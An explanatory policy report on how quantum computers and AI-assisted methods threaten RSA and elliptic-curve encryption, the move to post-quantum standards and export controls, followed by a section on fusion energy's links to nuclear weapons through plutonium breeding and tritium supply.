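To break RSA, an attacker has to split a large number into its two prime factors. For the number 15, Shor's algorithm does it like this:

1. Choose a base that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Raise 7 to the powers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …
3. Find the period, the number of steps before the remainders repeat. Here it is 4.
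4. Raise 7 to half the period, which gives 7² = 49.
5. Find the largest number that divides both 15 and 49 − 1 = 48, which is 3. Do the same for 15 and 49 + 1 = 50, which gives 5. These are the factors.

The method works because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 15 must divide 7⁴ − 1, which equals 48 × 50. 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. Some bases fail, such as 14, for which the period is 2 and the last step yields only 1 and 15. The attacker then has to choose another base. At least half of the possible bases work.

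Only the third step, finding the period, needs a quantum computer. A 2048-bit RSA number has 617 digits and its period can be nearly as long, so an ordinary computer would never reach the first repeat. A quantum computer puts its qubits into a combination of all the exponents, calculates the remainders together, and then makes the possible results interfere. Most of the results that remain give information about the period, and an ordinary computer uses them to complete the calculation.

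A version of the algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve encryption. The owner of a key creates the public part by adding a starting point on the curve to itself a secret number of times, and the algorithm recovers that number. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as hard for an ordinary computer to break as a 3,072-bit RSA key, but its smaller size makes it easier for a quantum computer to break.

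### The falling cost of an attack

Researchers at IBM and Stanford used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001, with seven qubits. Larger numbers are far harder because operations on qubits sometimes go wrong. Good qubits have roughly one error in every thousand to ten thousand operations, while an attack on real encryption takes tens of millions of operations or more. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit and check it constantly for errors. Estimates of the resources needed for an attack also include the number of Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that take up most of the running time.

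In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish researcher Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for under a week. Much of that saving came from letting a smaller machine run for longer. Later designs need fewer qubits and less time. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) estimates that a million qubits would need 2.66 days, and 3.18 million would need 16.2 hours.

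The estimate for elliptic curves fell abruptly in March 2026. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper mainly from Google, calculated that an attack on a 256-bit key needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A second design uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. The running time follows from the speed of the electronics that control the qubits:

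run time = number of Toffoli gates × 10 microseconds × 1.5

The attack would take 18 minutes with 70 million gates and 23 minutes with 90 million. An attacker can do half the work before seeing the victim's key, which leaves about 9 minutes for the 70-million-gate version. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes forge one before the original went through.

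The same month, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much smaller machine that holds individual atoms in laser beams. The machine can move any atom next to any other, which allows error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into each block. But operations on atoms are slow, so the smallest designs, with about 10,000 qubits, would take roughly three years to break one elliptic-curve key. A design with about 26,000 qubits would take around ten days.

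| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting qubits in a flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same kind of hardware |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Same kind of hardware |
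| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 10,000 to 26,000 | About three years to ten days | Neutral atoms, 0.1% errors, an error check every millisecond |

The low atomic figures are more doubtful than Google's. Most of the paper's contributors work at Oratomic, a company in the field, and their design depends on codes that are still largely untested. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026), nobody has yet demonstrated even the most basic operations with codes of this family. Atoms also escape from their traps. *Loss-correcting fault-tolerant quantum computing architecture for neutral atoms* (Sharma, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) reports that most estimates ignore this, and that machines will have to replace lost atoms about a hundred times faster than they do now.

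Even so, the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break 2048-bit RSA has fallen steeply. Xue and Covey put it at about a billion in 2010 and a million in 2025, which amounts to halving every eighteen months. All of that reduction came from better mathematics and better error-correcting codes. AI now helps with this work too. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search by a language model that found circuits for the attack with fewer gates than the 2019 design, which needed 2.7 billion. Such savings cannot continue forever, but a government that judges the danger only by the size of existing machines will underestimate it.

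### The best machines at the end of 2026

Existing machines are far too small for any of these attacks. Google's researchers ran experiments on up to 105 physical qubits, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The same report says the company Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran a calculation on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. The researchers did not claim that error correction protected the whole calculation.

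Announcements of higher logical qubit counts are hard to compare. The American company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that its code could detect errors but not correct them. A long calculation would therefore have to restart repeatedly. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes a run with 70 error-corrected logical qubits, far short of the 1,200 in Google's design.

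A quantum computer's reliability matters as much as its size. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% in November. If every gate in an attack were that reliable, 90 million gates would still produce about 450 errors.

Google's design needs nearly 5,000 times as many physical qubits as the 105 used in its experiments. The gap looks smaller for neutral atoms, because Cain and colleagues cite error-corrected processing on up to 500 atoms and a separate experiment that trapped 6,100 atoms but did no computation with them. Nobody has yet combined such numbers with accurate operations, quick replacement of lost atoms and months of continuous running. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one able to break the public-key encryption now in wide use, therefore looks years away, though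 nobody can say how many.

### Attacks that need no quantum computer

AI has meanwhile improved attacks that run on ordinary computers. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. On 3 September Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored one with 862 bits using the company's coding agent, Devin, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one with 896 bits using Claude. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) that the agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on idle graphics chips. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys.

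This method is still far from breaking a 2048-bit key. By the usual formula for its running time, factoring a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

Discoveries by AI companies are less visible but may matter more. On 2 December 2026 American agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so updating a faulty program will not remove them. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

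In between, Geller (2026) had reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that specialists saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is compatible with the statement, because a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. But Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the replacement of their encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the findings seriously. The NSA's new guidance still allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), so the agency presumably doesn't think that large RSA keys are about to fail.

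These discoveries could give their holders some of the leverage of a quantum computer without the hardware. The US government also learned of them before other governments did. The NSA could use them to spy, so rivals have reason to worry even if the US government intends only to improve its defences.

### Why stored messages are already at risk

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and wait for the means to read them. NSA (2026) warned in its December announcement that adversaries are already doing so. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether this matters for a given kind of secret. The secret is at risk if

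x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind.

Suppose a foreign ministry needs its cables to stay secret for ten years, needs five years to change its encryption, and expects a rival to have a quantum computer in nine. Ten plus five is more than nine, so the ministry is already too late to protect all its cables. A cable sent today must stay secret until 2036, but a rival that records it could read it in 2035. Changing the encryption tomorrow would not protect cables the rival recorded over the past year. A password that expires after one year is safe on the same assumptions, because one plus five is less than nine.

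It is unknown when a quantum computer will be able to break public-key encryption, and an unexpected mathematical advance could bring that date forward as much as a better machine could. Digital signatures, which show that a message or software update is genuine, are less urgent to replace in one respect, because an attacker cannot use a future computer to forge an update that a device installed last year. But some equipment has its signature checks built into the hardware, so a buyer who chooses a type that quantum computers could forge may later have to replace the whole device.

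### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that no known method solves quickly on either ordinary or quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets strangers establish a shared secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA provide digital signatures.

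In 2022 researchers broke two leading candidates on ordinary computers. Breaking one of them, SIKE, took about an hour on a single processor core. These breaks are good evidence that public testing finds weak designs, but they also show that a proposal can survive several years of expert scrutiny and still fail.

Web traffic has been fairly easy to move to post-quantum encryption because a few companies control most browsers and large servers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it carried used post-quantum key exchange. Browsers usually combine ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. Digital signatures, bank terminals, satellites and factory equipment are taking longer to move.

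President Trump signed two executive orders on quantum computing on 22 June 2026. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) opens with the threat to stored data. Matishak and Martin report that under this order the most important federal systems must use post-quantum methods for setting up keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish. The other order covers quantum research. Quantum Computing Report (2026) describes special pay rates for specialists and a larger FBI-led team to protect laboratories from espionage. Particle News' *Trump Orders US Push to Build a Quantum Computer by 2028* reports that the Department of Energy aims to host a machine useful to scientists by 2028.

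The Department of Energy's target and the 2035 deadline suggest different levels of urgency. A machine that is useful for science in 2028 need not be able to break encryption, but a seven-year gap leaves little margin if progress is faster than expected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes an earlier date for national security systems, with new NSA requirements due on 1 January 2027. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster change after the December disclosures.

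Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins in an early type of account that leaves the public key visible. Many of the owners have lost their private keys, so they cannot transfer the coins to a safer account. The first criminal with a quantum computer could take these coins. An intelligence service might leave them alone, because a theft on that scale would reveal that its machine existed.

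### An AI attack on the new standards

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, which an AI had found, on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Someone who knows only an awkward description of the grid struggles to find the grid point nearest to a given position. The standards' lattices have extra structure that makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster, and the new attack exploits that structure.

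The attack does not break the standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while the observable universe has something like 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The attack's advantage appears only as each structured part of the lattice grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA become stronger by adding more parts of the same size.

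The result is still a reason for caution. CIRG expects improvements soon, though it is not yet known whether any of them will make the actual standards easier to attack. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. But it found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are slower to use, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the largest practical keys and designing systems so that operators can replace one method quickly. Waiting would be worse, since RSA and elliptic curves can be broken with far fewer quantum operations than the new attack requires.

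### Google's withheld circuits

In March 2026 Google published an estimate of the computing resources its elliptic-curve attack would need, but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. Babbush and colleagues argue that people need reliable estimates so that they don't delay replacing their encryption, but that a detailed design would mainly help an attacker. The team therefore had to convince other scientists that the circuits existed without revealing them.

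The team used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the method behind it. They published a digital fingerprint of each circuit, which commits them to one design. They also wrote a program to test whether a circuit correctly adds points on an elliptic curve, the part of the attack that takes the most computation. The program calculated 9,000 test inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not pick easy ones. Special software then produced a short proof that the program had run as described and that the circuit had passed. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

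This is strong evidence, because a circuit that gave wrong answers to 0.1% of inputs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of passing all 9,000 tests (0.999 to the power of 9,000). But the proof covers only the logical qubits and gates, and the figure of 500,000 physical qubits still depends on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

Withholding the circuits gained very little time. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that independent researchers published a method requiring similar computing resources in June, three months later. Google's announcement may have helped them by showing specialists what was achievable. Software companies often keep a flaw secret for the few months it usually takes to repair it, but replacing the world's public-key encryption will take many years.

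### Export controls without a chokepoint

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring export licences for quantum computers above certain limits. The rule considers the number of working physical qubits together with the error rate of a basic two-qubit operation, since neither is much use without the other. These are some of the steps:

| Physical qubits | Needs a licence if the error rate is |
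|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | Anything |

When Quantinuum launched Helios in November 2025, it had 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%, which put it just outside the rule's limits. Two more qubits of the same quality would have brought it inside. The rule also covers special refrigerators, amplifiers, software and technical knowledge. It let foreign scientists keep working in American laboratories, although employers have to report on staff from China and some other countries. Specialists are scarce, and sending them home would have slowed American research too.

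The Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block any change, did not adopt these limits. Spain, France, Britain and Canada had already introduced matching national rules, and the European Union added the limits to its common list in 2025. Countries with equivalent rules are exempt from most of the American licences. *New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that several governments had adopted identical limits but would not explain them. The 34-qubit limit is puzzling because a well-equipped ordinary server can simulate an error-free quantum computer of that size.

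Quantum computing has no indispensable supplier comparable to ASML in chipmaking. Google and IBM build superconducting qubits, which need refrigerators colder than outer space. Quantinuum uses ions, while other firms use neutral atoms, light or silicon. Each approach has its own suppliers, among them Finnish and British refrigerator makers and German laser makers. The coldest refrigerators need helium-3, a rare gas that comes mostly from the decay of tritium in nuclear weapons programmes, but machines based on atoms do not need it.

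In 2024 the United States barred most sales to 22 Chinese quantum organisations. China makes its own refrigerators and processors for quantum computers, however, and in March 2025 its scientists described a superconducting machine with 105 qubits, the same number as Google's. Export controls may raise component prices and delay some purchases, but there is little sign so far that they have kept China from following the leaders. Customers can also use many quantum computers over the internet, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote access applies only to AI chips.

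### How much power the first machine would give

A quantum computer that could break public-key encryption would give its owner the greatest advantage if nobody else knew about it. Britain read German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine during the Second World War and kept this secret until 1974. A state that announced such a computer would prompt its rivals to adopt better encryption sooner, so it could hardly use the computer for open threats.

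The first owner would also have to choose targets carefully. At Google's estimated speed, a machine could break about 26,000 elliptic-curve keys a year. Most modern web connections create a new key each time, so this would expose about 26,000 conversations out of many billions. Older systems that use one RSA key for years are better targets, because breaking that key can expose everything the eavesdropper recorded in that time. A machine that needed a week for each RSA key could break about 50 a year. That would be valuable to a spy who knew which embassy or weapons laboratory to listen to, but it would not give access to everything at once.

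Unlike most decisive weapons, a code-breaking quantum computer can be countered by a defence that is already for sale and costs much less than the attack. States that replace their encryption before such a computer is built will protect their new messages, provided the new standards hold. Old equipment left in place will remain exposed, often in poorer states and neglected parts of rich ones. Upgrading later cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded. The computer's owner could therefore have a large advantage for a few years, but eventually be left mostly with old recorded messages, which become less valuable as their secrets age.

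### Simulation and sensing

Quantum computers could also simulate molecules and materials, which follow the same quantum rules. A popular test case is FeMoco, the part of a bacterial enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Factories do this at high temperature and pressure to make fertiliser. Understanding the enzyme better might lead to a cheaper process, but chemists would still have to invent it and companies would have to build it. Any strategic advantage from such work would come slowly and spread through trade, as with other general-purpose technologies. AI on ordinary computers is also improving at chemistry, so by the time quantum computers are large enough, there may be fewer useful problems that only they can solve.

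Quantum sensors are much closer to military use because they do not need a large computer. They measure time, movement, gravity or magnetic fields from their effects on atoms. In May 2024 a British team tested quantum navigation equipment on an aircraft, meant to keep it on course when an enemy jams satellite signals. A sensor that could find submarines across an ocean would matter far more, since it might threaten a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes an instrument eight times as sensitive. The sea and the Earth's magnetic field also add a lot of noise.

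## Fusion energy and its links to nuclear weapons

Nuclear fusion joins light atoms, whereas fission splits heavy ones. Fusion powers the sun and supplies much of the energy of a hydrogen bomb. Companies and governments hope to generate electricity with it, but fusion power stations, like code-breaking quantum computers, exist only as designs. The country that built the first good fusion power station would gain a source of energy, not a weapon. Fusion is still dual-use because its neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium, its fuel can make warheads more powerful, and some fusion experiments help scientists understand how nuclear weapons behave.

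### Joining deuterium and tritium

Most projects use two forms of hydrogen as fuel. Deuterium is common in seawater. Tritium is radioactive and hardly occurs in nature. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a helium nucleus and a free neutron:

deuterium + tritium → helium (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

MeV (million electronvolts) is a unit of energy for single particles. A gram of this fuel releases about 340 gigajoules, roughly four times as much as a gram of uranium-235 (Parisi 2026, *Scalable production of nuclear battery alpha emitters using fusion neutrons*). The neutron carries four fifths of the energy. A power station would absorb the neutrons in a thick layer around the fuel, called a blanket, and use the heat to drive a turbine.

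Nuclei repel each other, so fusing them typically requires temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. At that heat the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and it must not touch the walls of its container. *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations* (Lashanlo, 2026) describes the two main ways of confining it. Magnets can hold a very thin plasma for seconds or minutes, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Lasers can instead crush a tiny fuel pellet so fast that some of it fuses in the billionths of a second before it flies apart.

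### Energy gain and net electricity

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of fusion fuel than it had put in. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The facility's best shot, on 7 April 2025, produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

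However, the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot produced heat equal to less than 3% of that electricity. The facility also needs hours between shots. One record shot a day would produce an average of 100 watts of heat, about the power an incandescent light bulb uses.

Physicists call the ratio of fusion energy to the energy that heats the fuel Q. A Q above 1 is a scientific milestone, but a power station needs much more. Suppose its turbine converts 40% of the heat into electricity and its heating equipment is also 40% efficient:

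net electricity = 0.4 × (fusion power + heating power) − heating power ÷ 0.4 − other needs

For a plant with 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power and another 40 MW of demand from pumps and refrigerators, this gives:

| Q | Heating power | Electricity generated | Electricity used | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 400 MW | 1,290 MW | −890 MW |
| 10 | 50 MW | 220 MW | 165 MW | 55 MW |
| 25 | 20 MW | 208 MW | 90 MW | 118 MW |

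Pacific Fusion, a Californian company that plans to compress fuel with pulses of electric current, aims by 2030 to produce more fusion energy than its whole machine stores before a shot. The company says in World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility* (2026) that nobody has yet achieved this. It would be an intermediate step, because the heat would still have to be converted into electricity.

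### SPARC, BEST and ITER

No tokamak has reached a Q of 1. The Joint European Torus in Britain came closest, with about 0.67 in 1997. The leading candidate to pass 1 is SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts with unusually strong superconducting magnets. The company predicts that SPARC will produce 50 to 100 MW of fusion power with a Q above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

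*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) argues that outside physicists had mainly doubted that the company could build the magnets, and that it had tested 13 of the main ones by August. A machine designed for a Q of 10 can also fall well short and still pass 1, the threshold for net energy. The argument is good but limited, and it comes from the company's own blog. SPARC was about 80% complete when Canary Media's *'It'll take more': CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* quoted the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard. He expected net energy by early to mid-2027, but the company had originally aimed for 2025.

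| Machine | Method | Position in 2026 | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, United States | Lasers | Record gain of 4.13 | More powerful lasers |
| SPARC, United States | Tokamak | About 80% complete | First plasma and Q above 1 in 2027 |
| BEST, China | Tokamak | Assembly more than half done | Completion by the end of 2027, power demonstration around 2030 |
| ITER, France | Tokamak | Six of nine main sections installed | Deuterium-tritium operation in 2039 |

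The dates for BEST come from *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. If China meets them, BEST might generate the world's first fusion electricity. ITER, an international project, is much larger and is progressing more slowly, although *In pictures* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that workers installed the sixth section almost six months early.

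SPARC will not generate electricity or breed its own fuel. The company's first power station, ARC, must do both, and is meant to deliver about 400 MW to the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion, another American company, has promised Microsoft electricity by 2028 (TechSpot, *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*, 2026). These dates leave very little time to find out how well materials survive years of neutron damage.

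### The shortage of fuel

Deuterium supply will never limit fusion, since a cubic metre of seawater contains about 33 grams of it. Tritium is much harder to get. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power needs about 56 kg of tritium a year, because each reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases only 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules. Lashanlo cites an estimate that the existing stockpile is under 30 kg. Canadian fission reactors supply roughly 2 kg a year for civilian use, and a gram can cost $40,000.

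Power stations will therefore have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium. A neutron that hits lithium-6, the rarer form of the metal, can produce one tritium nucleus. Each fusion uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so a plant would make exactly as much tritium as it used if every neutron produced a tritium nucleus. Some neutrons always miss, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when hit by a fast one. Nobody has yet run such a system in a working fusion plant.

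Lithium-6 makes up only about 7% of natural lithium, and fusion plants may need tonnes of lithium enriched to between 30% and 90% lithium-6. The United States stopped its main enrichment process in 1963 because the process used large amounts of mercury. Researchers in Texas and Zürich announced a mercury-free method in 2025, but only China and Russia now produce lithium-6, according to the World Nuclear Association. A fast-growing American fusion industry could therefore depend on the country's main rivals for an essential material.

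### What cheap fusion power would be worth

Fusion could supply power at any hour from fuel that no foreign government could cut off, once a country had its own lithium-6. Constant power would suit data centres, and Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 MW from the planned ARC fusion plant, half the plant's expected output. A country with plenty of cheap electricity could run more AI chips, make more steel and aluminium, and desalinate more seawater.

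Exports might give more direct leverage. Russia already builds fission plants in Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, and the buyers will depend on it for fuel and servicing for years. A fusion customer would need less fuel but many spare parts. In ARC-class designs, operators periodically replace the vacuum vessel that holds the plasma, and at first only one company might be able to make it.

All this depends on fusion being cheap. The fuel costs little per unit of energy, but the buildings, magnets and maintenance may be expensive. Fission fuel is cheap too, yet the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, took about eleven years to build and cost more than $30 billion.

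Fusion also supplies no commercial electricity yet. An ARC plant running 90% of the time would generate about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year, so the United States would need roughly 135 of them to supply a tenth of its electricity. The solar panels China installed in 2024, about 277 gigawatts, generate on average about as much as a hundred ARC plants. Solar power needs batteries or other plants at night, but both already exist, and their prices may fall further before the first fusion station opens. Fusion's best market may be places with little sun, wind or land.

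### The case for a race with China

In October 2025, the Commission on the Scaling of Fusion Energy argued that the leading nation in fusion would gain economic advantages, energy independence and an edge in AI and national security. The commission was set up by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank whose chair, Eric Schmidt, called American leadership a "geopolitical necessity". Lashanlo reports that the commission fears a repeat of what happened with solar panels and batteries, where China built factories and supply chains on a scale that others could not match.

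There is evidence for this fear. The think tank estimated that China had spent $6.5 billion of public money on fusion since 2023, three times as much as the US government had. China also leads in fusion patents and reportedly trains ten times as many fusion PhDs. However, most American fusion funding is private, so the comparison of public spending leaves it out. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone has raised $4 billion from private investors, about 30% of all the capital raised by fusion companies worldwide. In 2024 the industry's trade association had 25 American member companies and three Chinese ones.

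The solar precedent also shows that inventing a technology first can matter less than making it cheaply. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in the United States in 1954, but China now makes most of the world's panels. That supports the commission's concern with factories and trained workers more than its concern with being first. The solar precedent also suggests a limit to China's leverage, because a country that has bought Chinese panels can keep generating electricity from them if China stops selling more. The owner of a fusion plant that needed Chinese parts every few years would be more exposed.

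### Declassification in 1958

American, British and Soviet scientists began working on magnetic fusion in secret around 1950. The work was secret partly because a successful machine would produce huge numbers of neutrons, which could be used to make plutonium. But the plasma kept escaping the magnetic field, and by the mid-1950s the three countries were facing many of the same problems and had few secrets worth protecting.

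In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who had led the Soviet bomb programme, surprised scientists at Britain's main atomic laboratory with a lecture on Soviet fusion experiments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their magnetic fusion research at a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958.

Openness soon helped both Soviet and Western researchers. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported far better results from a tokamak than anyone else had achieved. Western physicists doubted the reported temperatures, so in 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them by measuring the plasma. Laboratories elsewhere then switched to tokamaks.

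ITER began in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev proposed to Ronald Reagan that their countries build a fusion machine together. Its members are now China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays 45.6% of the construction cost and the others about 9.1% each, mostly by supplying parts. All members share the results and intellectual property. Russia has remained a member throughout its war in Ukraine, partly because the agreement has no provision for expelling a member.

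Laser fusion was treated differently because crushing a fuel pellet is more like what happens in a hydrogen bomb. Around 1970, the US government considered the ideas of KMS Fusion, a private company in Michigan, "born classified" under the Atomic Energy Act, even though the company was using its own money. In December 1993, the government released much of the physics but kept some details of target design and computer codes classified.

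Magnetic fusion research was easy to share because nobody expected to sell a power station soon. Companies now keep many of their designs secret for commercial reasons, and governments that cooperate on ITER are competing to build what comes after it.

### Breeding plutonium in a fusion plant

Neutrons can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, or thorium into uranium-233, and either product can fuel a bomb. The neutron generators now on sale produce at most about 10¹¹ neutrons a second, too few to make a significant amount of either material, but a commercial fusion plant would produce about 10²⁰.

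*Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (Ball, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) simulated an ARC-class plant whose operators had added 5 to 50 tonnes of uranium or thorium to its blanket. At 500 MW of fusion power, the plant took less than six months to produce 8 kg of fissile material, the "significant quantity" that inspectors treat as enough for one bomb. The researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where ARC was first designed, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

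In normal operation the risk is low. A fusion plant might contain a few grams of uranium in its instruments and small amounts in other equipment, but it does not need tonnes. A fission reactor makes plutonium whenever it runs on ordinary uranium fuel, so inspectors have to keep track of the plutonium. In most fusion plants, they would only have to check that there was no uranium beyond these small amounts. The 1946 plan for international control relied on a similarly simple test for uranium plants.

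The bigger worry is that a government might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, expel inspectors and quickly convert a plant to make fissile material. Ball and colleagues also found that raising the proportion of lithium-6 in the lithium greatly slows this production. Designers could use this as a safeguard, but they would need more lithium-6, which can itself be used in weapons.

Some companies may also want uranium-like materials in their plants. Parisi, who works for Marathon Fusion, proposes using neutrons to make fuel for long-lasting nuclear batteries from thorium, neptunium or uranium. He concedes that a blanket with uranium could yield several tonnes of high-purity plutonium a year, enough for hundreds of bombs. The risk looks more manageable with thorium and neptunium because they produce intensely radioactive by-products that make the material harder to handle. If such businesses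 succeed, inspectors could no longer treat the presence of these materials as evidence of cheating.

A government that wanted a bomb soon would probably still use fission reactors or enrichment plants, which already work, cost less than a fusion plant and are easier to hide. Fusion plants become a serious proliferation concern only if they spread to countries that have no other source of fissile material.

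### What laser fusion teaches weapons designers

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and uses the National Ignition Facility to study how materials behave under the extreme conditions in a weapon. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that the facility has done its first experiment with fusion output for modernising the nuclear stockpile, though damage to its optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy. In April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, approved stronger lasers for the same work (NNSA, 2026).

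China appears to be building a laser fusion centre at Mianyang, with an experiment chamber about 50% larger than that of the comparable American facility. Jimmy Goodrich, an American specialist on China quoted by Lashanlo, points out that China's nuclear weapons laboratory leads several of the country's most advanced fusion projects. The American facility also belongs to a weapons laboratory, so the connection alone does not show what either country mainly wants its lasers for.

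A laser fusion facility would be of limited use to a country without nuclear weapons. Every known hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and the laser does not supply the plutonium or uranium for one. The existing nuclear powers also developed hydrogen bombs decades before they had powerful fusion lasers. Laser fusion therefore mostly helps states that already have warheads to maintain and improve them without nuclear tests.

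Private companies could spread some of this knowledge, because they train people and write software for similar physics. Pacific Fusion already has ties to the weapons programme. In August 2026, as it began building in New Mexico, it signed a memorandum on cooperation with NNSA. This cooperation gives the government some influence over what the company shares, but it may also make foreign partners suspicious of a machine the company presents as a step towards cheap electricity.

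### Tritium for warheads

A small amount of tritium in a fission bomb makes the explosion larger and lets designers use less fissile material. Governments keep the exact quantities secret, but outside specialists usually estimate a few grams per warhead. At 4 grams each, the 56 kg of tritium that a fusion plant burns per gigawatt-year would be enough for 14,000 warheads, more than exist in the world.

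That comparison exaggerates the danger, because the plant uses up nearly all the tritium it makes. Ball and colleagues note that a large diversion could leave a plant unable to fuel itself. But an amount that is small for a power station could still matter to an arsenal. Forty grams would supply about ten warheads, and a one-gigawatt plant burns that much in a little over six hours. Tritium also seeps into metal and decays by about 5% a year, so accounts would never balance exactly. A 1% error in a year's consumption would be 560 grams.

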